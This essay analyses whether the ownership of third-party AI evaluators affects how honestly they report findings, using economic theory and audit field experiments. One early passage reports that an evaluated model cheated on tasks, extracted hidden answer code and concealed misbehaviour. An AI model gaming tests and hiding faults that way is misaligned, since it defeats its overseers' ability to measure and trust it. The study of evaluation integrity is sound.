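# Does the Ownership Form of Third-Party AI Evaluators Affect How Honestly They Report?

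## What AI evaluators do, who can own them, and how a report gets softened

A third-party AI evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company (the developer) that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety practices, and reports what it finds. Typical questions are whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into a computer network, do AI research without human help, or deceive its users. Developers also run such tests themselves, but unlike outside evaluators, they have products to launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how launch dates put pressure on internal safety teams to examine less or sign off early.

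The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, divides evaluators' work into checking the developer's own tests and reasoning, testing the model with the evaluator's own methods, and providing expertise that the developer lacks. Much of this work depends on confidential information, so the customers, insurers and officials who read the results usually cannot repeat the work and have to trust it.

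That trust is misplaced if evaluators soften their findings. An evaluator softens a finding by leaving it out or by reporting it as less serious than the evaluator believes it is. Evaluators differ in who owns them, and a venture capitalist, a charity's board and a government minister want different things from an organisation. These differences may affect how honestly evaluators report, but nobody has yet measured whether they do.

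### From contract to publication

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how much AI models can do on their own, published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluation followed roughly the same steps as any other, and a result can become too mild at each step.

At present, the developer usually chooses its evaluator, so a developer that knows which evaluators are strict can hire a more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues worry about companies "shopping for favorable auditors" and propose standard contract terms as a partial remedy. A developer can get a lenient report even from an honest evaluator, by choosing one that sincerely sets a high bar for calling something dangerous.

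The contract then sets the scope of the evaluation. If the scope is narrow, a developer can truthfully say that outsiders tested its model even though they did not examine the worst risks, and a reader who sees only that the model "passed" cannot tell what the test left out. Developers have views about scope. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to follow. Evaluators also narrow the scope, sometimes for good reasons. METR explained in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that it focused on what the model could do and gave less attention to whether the model was inclined to misbehave, because it thinks capability is currently the more important limit on catastrophic risk.

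Evaluators' findings also depend on how much access the developer gives them. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version (the name suggests one without the usual safety restrictions), updated answers to a questionnaire about risk, and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. Even evaluators who work inside a developer's offices run into limits. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, on the "very narrow scopes" of OpenAI's programme for such embedded evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), one participant, Apollo Research, says that OpenAI narrowed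 its pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users. When access is this limited, an evaluator can truthfully report that it found no evidence of a problem, and readers can still find the result more reassuring than they should.

Evaluators have considerable discretion in how they test a model, and a low score alone doesn't show whether the model or the test was weak. Much depends on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps, and on how much computation the evaluator allows. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model attacked simulated computer networks. Raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved its performance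 by up to 59%, and the score was still rising at the largest budget. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have unknowingly understated the danger. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators also have little time, rarely more than a few weeks and often only days.

Then somebody has to decide what counts as a result. METR's usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task, counted in the time a human would need, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon therefore depends almost entirely on how it treats the cheating:

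| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. An evaluator anxious to please could have published only the first without lying or departing from its standard procedure.

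Before drafting begins, a report can become too mild without being deliberately softened, because the evaluator may believe every word. During drafting, the evaluator knows what it found and has to choose how to describe it. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated and concealed misbehaviour. It said the detection of this behaviour was a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch something worse, and added that a future model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more, since that model could have learned to hide them. METR's argument is reasonable and openly stated, but another evaluator could have written an alarming paragraph about the same observations, and a timid one could have moved them to a footnote. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons an evaluator might be timid. It needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model, and bad press about a finding can damage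 the relationship.

The evaluator then usually sends the draft to the developer. This is reasonable, because evaluators make factual mistakes and see trade secrets. But a developer with the right to remove secrets can also remove the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion, and one with a right of approval can block the whole report. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, although METR states that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. More subtly, an evaluator that expects an objection may leave the criticism out of the draft, so there is no redaction for anyone to discover.

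Delaying publication can reduce a finding's impact even if its wording doesn't change. One of OpenAI's principles for assessors is that developers should have time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers follow a similar practice, which keeps attackers from exploiting a flaw before it is fixed. But the delay also means customers may use a model for some time before they learn what was wrong with it.

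Evaluators can also overstate a model's capabilities or risks. If METR had reported only the 270 hours, it would have made GPT-5.6 Sol look far more capable than its evidence supported. OpenAI's playbook warns that an attack test with too large a budget can overstate how likely or how severe a problem is. Scoring rules can have the same effect. Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research discusses whether to give developers bad marks for whatever they refuse to disclose. Doing so removes the reward for hiding things, but the marks no longer represent the evaluator's best guess about the risk. When the ratings project AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security for disclosing little, some staff at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible.

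Money and conviction may also push evaluators in this direction. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a possible catastrophe. An evaluator whose donors expect danger has some reason to find it, much as an evaluator has some reason to give clients the clean results they expect. These ties don't show that anyone has exaggerated.

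### Ownership and its five forms

Here, an owner is whoever has both the right to control an organisation and the right to its residual earnings, which are the revenue left after paying wages, suppliers and lenders. A manager with a bonus is not an owner, because they share in the earnings but answer to someone else. Neither is a regulator, which can give a firm orders but does not share in its earnings. Five forms of ownership come up in discussions of AI evaluation.

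In a venture-backed firm, investment funds buy shares in a young company and usually take seats on its board, while founders and staff hold most of the rest. The funds hope to sell their shares within several years for many times what they paid, so their residual earnings come mostly from a rise in the company's value and only rarely from a yearly payout.

A nonprofit has a board that controls it but no owners. It may charge fees and earn a surplus, but under the nondistribution constraint, it cannot pay that surplus to the people who control it. It can still pay good salaries, and it needs income to cover them.

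The owners of a worker cooperative are the people who work in it. Each member normally has one vote in electing the board, and the members share the surplus, often in proportion to hours or pay. A cooperative can borrow from outsiders, but the members keep control.

A government institute belongs to the state. Ministers or senior officials appoint its head and set its budget, and the treasury covers any shortfall. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works on shared methods for evaluating advanced AI. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists nine countries and the European Union as members.

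In a client-paid partnership, senior professionals own the firm together, choose its managers and divide its profits, as partners in law and accounting firms traditionally do. The organisations the firm examines pay its fees. The label describes both who owns the firm and who pays it, but the two are separate, since a partnership could also be hired by a regulator.

### Owner, payer, chooser, publisher

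The same confusion is common in discussions of independence. Who owns an evaluator, who pays it, who chooses it for a given job, and who controls its access and what it may publish are four questions whose answers can vary separately.

Two nonprofits could have identical legal charters but different relationships with the developer whose models they test. The developer picks the first from a list of candidates, pays its fee, decides what it may see and can veto its report. A foundation funds the second, which chooses what to test, uses the same public service as any other customer, and publishes when it likes. Neither has an owner, so ownership cannot explain any difference in how candid they are, but the first has three reasons to go easy on the developer that the second lacks.

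Existing contracts already separate payment from control to some extent. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay every outside assessor, though some decline, and has a right to review and approve what they publish. An evaluator that declines the fee can therefore still need OpenAI's approval to publish. The nonprofit Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for an embedded pilot, but according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for further access. For evaluators that do take a fee, OpenAI says that payment never depends on the result, but Brundage and colleagues observe that an evaluator may still expect the result to affect whether it gets future work.

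All this makes the evidence harder to interpret. If investor-owned inspectors in some industry are lenient, but the companies they inspect also choose and pay them, the leniency might come from the investors, the fees or the way inspectors are chosen. Comparing them with inspectors that differ in all three ways would not show which.

### What would count as evidence of dishonesty

An evaluator reports dishonestly when its report doesn't match what it found. A mild or mistaken report doesn't prove dishonesty by itself, because the model may be safe or the evaluator may have missed something. Good evidence would be an internal draft that rates a risk as high when the published version rates it as moderate, or a test log that records a failure the report omits.

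When drafts and logs are private, researchers can partly make up for the missing evidence with a back-check. A second tester independently examines a sample of the same cases, and researchers compare the two sets of results. One disagreement means little, but a long run of disagreements is hard to explain by chance if the original evaluator's results always favour the client.

Both approaches are difficult with AI models. A second evaluator would need the same version of the model and the same access, and even then honest testers could disagree widely. For example, METR's 95% confidence interval around its 11-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from 5 hours to 40. The private records mostly stay unpublished, sometimes for good reasons. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in a piece that UK AISI (the AI Security Institute) summarises, argues that evaluators should be open about methods but withhold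 details that could help someone misuse a model, such as the data behind tests on biological weapons.

Readers therefore often get an evaluator's conclusion without the private information behind it. Buck Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an accusation. METR's report does this to some extent. METR found its own measurements unreliable, so it relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Nothing suggests that this conclusion was wrong or that METR's statement about the review was inaccurate, but outsiders have no earlier draft to compare with the published one. Developers also sometimes use outside evaluators without naming them, as Brundage and colleagues note, which leaves readers with even less information.

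## What economic theory predicts for each form of ownership

Readers of an AI evaluation rely on a product they cannot inspect. Economists have studied this problem for decades in other fields, including life insurance, nursing homes and company accounts. Their theories give some reason to expect that an evaluator's honesty depends on who owns it, and stronger reason to expect that it depends on who hires it.

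### Who ends up owning a firm

*Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) restates a theory that Hansmann set out at length in his 1996 book, *The Ownership of Enterprise*. He starts with a firm's suppliers and customers. Investors supply capital, workers supply labour, and customers buy what the firm produces. The owners nearly always come from one of these groups. On this view, an ordinary company is a kind of cooperative whose members supply money.

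A firm may be able to exploit people who deal with it only by contract, because they have no other firm to deal with, have made investments that are useless elsewhere, or know much less than the firm does about what it is selling. Owning the firm removes most of the problem. Early in the twentieth century, for example, American farmers couldn't easily tell what was in the fertiliser and hybrid seed they bought, and investor-owned producers took advantage of this, so farmers formed supply cooperatives that they owned. Investor-owned firms regained the market once farmers could check quality, which federal disclosure rules helped them do.

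Ownership also has costs, and Hansmann discusses three. Owners have to monitor the managers, who may otherwise run the firm for their own benefit. They have to make decisions together, which takes time and can produce bad compromises when they want different things. They also bear the risk that the firm does badly. Orts's review of Hansmann's 1996 book lists a fourth cost from the book, the cost of changing from one form of organisation to another.

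Hansmann thinks the difficulty of making decisions collectively matters most in determining who owns a firm. Employees should be good at monitoring managers, yet scattered shareholders, who are bad at it, own many of the largest companies. Families accept enormous risks to own grain farms. But firms with many owners whose interests conflict are rare. Leading law firms often used to divide profits strictly by the partners' age, which gave no partner a financial reason to work harder but left them all with less to fight about.

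Hansmann's prediction comes from adding up these costs. Ownership tends to go to the group *j* for which this total is smallest:

*cost to group j of owning the firm + the sum of every group's costs of contracting with a firm that j owns*

Suppose that investors can own a fertiliser company at a cost of $1m a year, but farmers then lose $10m a year to bad fertiliser, for a total of $11m. If the farmers own it, running the cooperative costs them $4m and lenders charge an extra $2m, for a total of $6m, so the farmers should end up as owners. If a disclosure law then cuts the farmers' losses under investor ownership from $10m to $2m, that total falls to $3m and the investors should return. (These numbers are invented.)

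The sum only includes costs to people who deal with the firm. Most readers of an AI evaluation have no contract with the evaluator, so the sum leaves out whatever they lose by trusting a softened report. Hansmann argues that the forms of ownership that survive in a competitive market are usually efficient. Even if he's right, evaluators could settle on the form that minimizes total costs for developers, investors and staff while serving readers badly.

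### When the buyer is not the reader

A farmer who bought bad fertiliser both paid for it and suffered from it. When a developer pays for an evaluation, a bad one mostly harms businesses that build on the AI model, insurers, officials and the public. The developer may be quite happy with a report that is too mild. Customer ownership protected the farmers, but here it would mean that the companies being evaluated own the evaluator.

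The readers would make better owners in principle, but there are too many of them and most don't know each other. In Hansmann's theory, groups like this can rely on a nonprofit, which has no owner who could profit at their expense, or on a government, which he describes as a consumer cooperative that covers a territory and charges its members taxes.

A developer may still want a strict evaluator if its own customers insist on one. A bank deciding whether to use an AI model might ignore a report from an evaluator known to be lenient, and the developer would have wasted its money. This incentive depends on the bank being able to tell strict evaluators from lenient ones. If the bank only checks that a third party has tested the model, the developer gains nothing by hiring a strict evaluator.

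### Why a nonprofit might cheat less

In 1980, Hansmann explained nonprofits as a response to "contract failure", which occurs when buyers can't tell whether they got what they paid for. People who give to Oxfam to feed famine victims can't see what their own contribution bought. If Oxfam had owners, they could keep the money and deliver little. The nondistribution constraint, which bars a nonprofit from distributing profits to the people who control it, removes that reward. Managers then need some other reason to do a good job, and Hansmann suggests pride, professionalism and belief in the organisation's goals.

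*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* objects that Hansmann's theory fails to distinguish donors from customers, and that contract failure explains only nonprofits that serve donors. Nonprofit evaluators can have either. A foundation that funds tests of AI models is in much the same position as Oxfam's donors, because it wants good work done for other people and can't easily check it. A developer that pays a nonprofit's fee is a customer. The nondistribution constraint may reassure the developer that the evaluator won't overcharge it, but readers are worried about whether the evaluator reports honestly.

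In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) turned Hansmann's idea into a mathematical model. An entrepreneur chooses to run either a for-profit or a nonprofit, sells a product, and only then decides how good to make it. No court can verify the quality. Better quality costs money, but the entrepreneur suffers a loss of *b*, through guilt or damaged reputation, for each missing unit of quality.

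The owner of a for-profit keeps every dollar saved by cutting corners, so they raise quality only until one more unit would cost *b*. The head of a nonprofit can spend the savings only on perks such as better offices and longer holidays, which are worth less to them than cash. If a dollar of perks is worth 50 cents to them, they will keep raising quality until one more unit would cost 2*b*, so the nonprofit's product is better even though its head is just as selfish as the for-profit's owner.

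In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, even a selfish person may choose the nonprofit form, because customers foresee the better quality and pay more for it. This reason applies poorly to AI evaluation, since a developer that wants a mild report won't pay extra for a strict one. The model's account of incentives fits better. An evaluator can earn money by softening a report but may feel guilty about it, and the nonprofit form reduces the value of the money without reducing the guilt. Glaeser and Shleifer mention one nonprofit that certifies other people's products, the Gemological Institute of America, which grades diamonds. They presume it is a nonprofit partly to assure buyers that it has little to gain from favouring sellers.

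*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory (2026)* argues that it is a mistake to compare a nonprofit manager's gain from cheating with a for-profit manager's, because each manager does what is best for themselves. On this view, managers of both kinds will cheat, because poor work saves effort as well as money. I think this is a good objection where the cheating consists of skipping tests. It is weaker when an evaluator already has the results and is deciding how to describe them, because writing "moderate risk" takes about as much effort as writing "high risk". The size of the gain also matters if cheating has a downside for the manager. For example, a manager who would cheat for $1m despite a guilty conscience may refuse to do so for $10,000.

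Nonprofits might also be more honest because of who founds them. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, under some assumptions, entrepreneurs who care more about quality are more likely to choose the nonprofit form. If that explains the difference, turning an existing company into a nonprofit would do little to make it more honest. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* gives a reason to doubt even this sorting. A dishonest, inefficient entrepreneur would have earned little profit anyway, and so gives up very little by founding a nonprofit.

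Hansmann also cautions against inferring much from a nonprofit's existence. American savers once had good reason to prefer nonprofit savings banks, because they couldn't trust an investor-owned bank to still have their money years later. Regulation and deposit insurance removed that reason, but the nonprofit banks remained for a long time because nobody who controlled them stood to gain by selling. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) credits Hansmann's theory with significant explanatory power but says the world has changed. In AI evaluation, at least, evaluators still know much more than their readers do.

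### When a government should do the work itself

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should provide a service with its own employees rather than hire a contractor. They assume that no contract can cover every situation. The person running the service can work on cutting costs, which tends to damage quality, or on improving quality. Public and private provision differ in who can approve these changes.

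A private contractor can cut costs without anyone's approval. The contractor has to negotiate with the government to be paid for an improvement, and in the model they split the gain equally. A public manager needs approval for both kinds of change, and gets less than half of the gain if the government could carry out the idea with a replacement manager.

| Share that falls on the person in charge | Money saved by cutting costs | Resulting damage to quality | Value of improvements |
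|---|---|---|---|
| Private contractor | all | none | half |
| Public manager | half or less | half or less | half or less |

The contractor therefore cuts costs too much, while the public manager does too little to cut costs or improve quality. In the model, private provision is always cheaper, but its quality may be better or worse. Public provision is clearly better when the quality lost to cost-cutting is worth almost as much as the money saved, and either quality has little room to improve or public employees have nearly as much reason as contractors to improve it.

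Hart and colleagues' main example is prisons. A company called ESMOR won a contract to run an immigration detention centre in New Jersey with a low bid that assumed low wages. The contract specified what kind of workers ESMOR had to hire, but its wording allowed people who had only guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The case for contractors is stronger for weapons, because a government can specify how a weapon has to perform and new ideas are very valuable.

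AI evaluation resembles both. An evaluator can save money by using less experienced staff or giving the AI model a smaller computing budget, and a reader may never notice that the evaluation is worse. This favours a government institute. But the methods are young and need to improve quickly as AI models become more capable, which favours private evaluators. I don't see how Hart and colleagues' theory could settle which is better without an estimate of the size of each effect.

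Competition often strengthens the case for private provision, because customers can leave a supplier that cuts corners. Hart and colleagues think competition would work well for schools, where parents choose. They think letting convicts choose their prison would probably be a bad idea, since contractors would compete by tolerating gangs and drugs, and perhaps by making escape easy. Letting developers choose their own evaluators poses a similar problem. If judges chose the prison instead, Hart and colleagues note, contractors would cater to what the judges wanted, which might not be best for society. A public body that assigned evaluators to developers would likewise need good motives of its own.

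The basic model assumes that officials want what society wants. Hart and colleagues later drop this assumption and find that politicians who take bribes privatise too much, while politicians who reward their supporters with public jobs privatise too little. A government that owns an AI evaluator could have a different conflict of interest. A minister who hopes a developer will invest in the country may not welcome a report that the developer's latest model is dangerous.

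### The price of an honest report

These theories mostly treat quality as a single thing, but DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, divided it in two. She defined the quality of a financial statement audit as the market's estimate of the probability that the auditor will both "discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach". Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list this as one of the two most cited definitions. The other, from 2014, equates higher audit quality with greater assurance that the financial reporting is good.

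On DeAngelo's definition, an auditor who finds 80% of problems but reports only half of those has a quality of 40%. A much less skilled auditor who finds 50% and reports them all has a higher quality, 50%. Softening findings lowers the chance that an evaluator reports a problem, while poor access and short deadlines mostly lower the chance that it finds one.

DeAngelo also explained why an auditor might keep quiet. Once an auditor has learned how a client's business works, it can do next year's audit more cheaply than a newcomer could, so it can expect to profit from that client for years unless the client leaves. *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the American watchdog group POGO, describes how companies choose, pay and can fire their own auditors. The expected cost of an honest report is therefore the future profit from the client multiplied by the added chance of losing the client.

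The auditor's other clients give it a reason to be honest, because it may lose their business if people find out that it kept quiet for one client. DeAngelo concluded that large auditors have more reason to be honest, since they have more to lose and depend less on any one client. This isn't very encouraging for AI evaluators, most of which are small and have only a few potential clients. Those developers might not mind that an evaluator had been lenient with a competitor, unless their own customers or regulators made them care.

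### A worked example

The theories can be combined in a simple inequality. It is a home-made illustration and not a published result. Softening a report pays for the person who decides what goes into it when

**s(dV − qR) > qL + m**

where

- *s* is that person's share of the evaluator's surplus;
- *d* is the added chance of losing the client after a harsh report;
- *V* is the value of the client's future business;
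- *q* is the chance that someone exposes the softening;
- *R* is the value of the business the evaluator loses if that happens;
- *L* is what the person would then have to pay out of their own pocket; and
- *m* is the personal cost of misreporting, such as guilt, in dollars.

Suppose that a harsh report raises the chance of losing a $10m client by 40 percentage points. Softening the report then saves the evaluator an expected $4m. But it also carries a 10% chance of exposure, which would cost the evaluator $20m of business, so the expected cost is $2m. The evaluator's net gain, the term in brackets, is therefore $2m.

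The table shows what happens to four people who face this decision. The last column assumes the client has no say in who evaluates it, so *d* is zero and the bracket becomes minus $2m.

| Who decides | s | L | Net gain before m, client chooses | Net gain before m, client cannot choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole owner | 1 | 0 | $2m | −$2m |
| One of ten partners, personally liable | 0.1 | $5m | −$300,000 | −$700,000 |
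| One of ten partners, not liable | 0.1 | 0 | $200,000 | −$200,000 |
| Nonprofit director | 0.02 | 0 | $40,000 | −$40,000 |

When the client chooses, the sole owner softens the report unless *m* is more than $2 million, which would take an unusually strong conscience. The partner without liability softens it unless *m* exceeds $200,000, and the nonprofit director unless *m* exceeds $40,000. The director's 2% stands for perks and pay that depend on how well the organisation does. The partner with liability doesn't soften the report even if *m* is zero.

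Liability deters the partner so well because they receive only a tenth of the gain but pay the whole $5m. The same liability would reduce the sole owner's gain from $2m to $1.5m, which is still a large temptation. Economists usually regard small shares as a weakness of worker-owned firms, because a worker who is one of *N* owners gets only 1/*N* of the benefit of working harder. But that worker also gets only 1/*N* of the benefit of softening a report, so small shares help keep reports honest.

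Ownership changes *s*, which makes the temptation larger or smaller but can't turn a gain into a loss. Whether softening brings a gain or a loss depends on the bracket, which depends on how much business is at stake and whether the client can take it away. With these numbers, the bracket reaches zero when *d* falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Below 0.2, no one in the table gains from softening, including the sole owner with no conscience.

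If both *L* and *m* are zero, *s* has no effect. A person with no liability and no scruples will soften a report for 2% of $2m as readily as for all of it. The critics of contract-failure theory are right about such people, because ownership can only make a difference to people who have something to weigh against the money.

Because a nonprofit director has a smaller share than a sole owner, the director has less to gain from pleasing a client but also less to lose by damaging the evaluator's reputation. When the client can't choose its evaluator, softening a report would cost the owner $2m and the director only $40,000. If the developer hinted at a future job worth an extra $50,000, the director might be tempted, but the owner would not be.

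### Where the inequality goes wrong

The inequality assumes that the owner will still own the evaluator when a softened report is exposed, but an investor who plans to sell in two years may not. If half of the risk of exposure falls after the sale, the investor's expected cost drops from $2m to $1m, and the net gain from softening rises to $3m. The client's future business still counts in full, because it raises the sale price. A careful buyer would pay less for an evaluator whose reports might be unsound, but buyers may find the reports as hard to judge as other readers do.

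This is an exception to the rule that ownership only changes the size of the temptation. Suppose *d* is 0.15, so that softening avoids an expected loss of $1.5m. An owner who intends to stay compares this with $2m and reports honestly, while one who intends to sell compares it with $1m and softens. Investors in a venture-backed evaluator usually intend to sell. The people who control a nonprofit can sell its business too, but they can't keep the proceeds.

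Donors can put the same pressure on an evaluator as clients. A foundation that gives an evaluator $2m a year for five years is worth $10m to it, as much as the client in the example. If the foundation might withdraw its funding after an unwelcome report, *d* is above zero even though no developer pays the evaluator. If the donor expects AI to be dangerous, the evaluator is tempted to exaggerate a finding rather than soften it.

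Glaeser and Shleifer have a more favourable view of donations. In their model, managers of a nonprofit with more money value additional perks less, so they have less reason to cut corners. Donors give less when an organisation is already rich, which may be why some nonprofits with large endowments deliberately keep themselves short of cash. Doing so might help raise money, but it's a poor way to run an evaluator because it makes the loss of a donor harder to survive.

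Some rewards don't pass through the evaluator's accounts. A researcher at a nonprofit may care more about testing the next AI model than about any fee. If continued access is worth $200,000 to the director in the example, and a harsh report adds a 40% chance of losing it, softening the report is worth another $80,000. This is twice the director's original gain, and the nondistribution constraint doesn't reduce it. Preventing the developer from choosing its evaluator would help only if the developer also couldn't restrict the evaluator's access.

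Members' desire to protect their jobs creates a similar problem in worker cooperatives. Imagine a cooperative of 50 people who share its surplus equally, so that each has the same 2% share as the nonprofit director and would gain $40,000 from softening. Suppose that either losing the client or being exposed would close the cooperative, and that each member would then lose $150,000 in pay before finding comparable work. Softening removes a 40% chance of closure and adds a 10% chance, so it is worth another $45,000 to each member, slightly more than the gain from the surplus. Employees of an investor-owned evaluator can have the same worry, and although they don't control the company, they write the first draft of the report.

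## Randomised experiments on how auditors are chosen and paid

In theory, an evaluator has much less reason to soften a report if the organisation it examines can't choose who does the job. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year trial of this idea with factory pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which they ran with the state's environmental regulator. The trial changed how auditors got their work and their pay, but not the ownership of the audit firms.

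### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. The plants with the greatest potential to pollute had to use an engineering college or similar institution. The others hired and paid a private audit firm, and the trial covered these plants. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to both the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, audit teams needed technical qualifications, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

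Nobody involved thought the system worked. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that kept the old system during the trial paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees. At these prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

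The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put 233 of them on new terms for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
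- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the colleges back-checked a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

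The back-checks revealed a great deal of invention. For airborne particles, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants met it, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they would show compliance without attracting attention:

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
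|---|---|---|
| Plants on the old terms | 73% | 19% |
| Plants on the new terms | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings at plants on the old terms were within the limit, but auditors reported a figure 29 percentage points higher. The new terms shrank this gap by 23 points, eliminating about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Some auditors still cheated, as the 39% in the table suggests.

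About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants on the new terms than in the comparison group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping their readings cuts it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used its powers, which left plants slightly over the limit with little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

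### Same firms, different terms

In the first year, 9 of the 42 audit firms worked for plants in both groups at once, and in the second year 15 of 34 did. Among these firms, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant on the new terms than at one on the old terms. The difference across the whole sample was 15 points. So the new terms made the same firms report more honestly, without a change of owner, rather than attracting more honest firms.

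The 18-point figure comes from auditors' reports alone. Plants on the new terms were becoming cleaner, which should have made such a difference harder to find. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the back-check reading from the auditor's, is possible only for a smaller sample. Its within-firm estimate is in the same direction but less certain (*p* = 0.12).

In the notation of the earlier inequality, the new terms cut *d*, the added chance of losing the client after a harsh report, to roughly zero. They also raised *q*, the chance of exposure, but left *s*, the decision-maker's share of the surplus, unchanged. These changes removed most of the false reports, so a change of ownership could have done little more to reduce dishonesty under the new terms.

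Audit firms invented many readings under the old terms, and the trial can't show whether nonprofits or cooperatives would have invented fewer. Colleges did the back-checks, but the plants neither chose nor paid them for this work, so their accuracy doesn't show that colleges are more honest than firms.

The trial also cannot show which of the new terms mattered most. All the treated plants got the whole package, because 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also expected some parts to fail on their own. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses, the plant can look for a lenient one. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can go on inventing readings. Back-checks are weak if a reputation for leniency still brings in business.

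There is suggestive evidence about two of the parts, pay for accuracy and back-checks. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants on the new terms rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. The researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at plants on the old terms after a back-check at one of their clients, presumably because they realised they could be checked again.

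The researchers estimate that the new system costs about $1,300 per plant and that the benefit from lower pollution is $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. Two years is also a short time for auditors and plants to find ways around new rules. The colleges, for instance, might eventually have colluded with the auditors they checked.

### Random assignment in Italy

The closest thing to a follow-up since 2020 is a study of a change in Italian law. Italian mayors used to choose the professional auditors who oversaw their municipality's budget. A 2011 reform replaced this with a random draw, which took effect in each municipality when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) used these dates as a natural experiment and compared municipalities that had already switched with those that had not.

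Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited, and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Both figures fell to 1% or less. Municipalities with a randomly drawn auditor spent 9% more on repaying debt and increased their budget surplus by 8%. They did so without cutting spending, largely by collecting over 20% more property tax, some of it on buildings that owners had hidden from the tax authorities.

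The reform mainly changed who chose the auditor, which helps isolate the effect of that choice. It also added about 14,000 new auditors to the pool, and much of the improvement in small municipalities came from these newcomers. But larger municipalities could only draw auditors with previous experience, and their finances improved too. The effect was stronger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term and could still have hoped to be reappointed by the mayor. This is the pattern we would expect if auditors had been going easy on mayors to keep their jobs.

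However, Vannutelli measured municipal finances, not whether auditors' reports were true. Italian auditors also advise on budgets, so a better budget might reflect better advice. Vannutelli found larger effects where auditors had more expertise, which is a reason to be careful about choosing auditors at random when few people can do the work well. The reform was also unpopular with the people it constrained, and in 2019 large municipalities won back the right to appoint the head of their audit committee.

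In August 2025, India issued rules that randomly assign registered environmental auditors nationwide, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could still damage the auditors' credibility.

### Laboratory markets and honest mistakes

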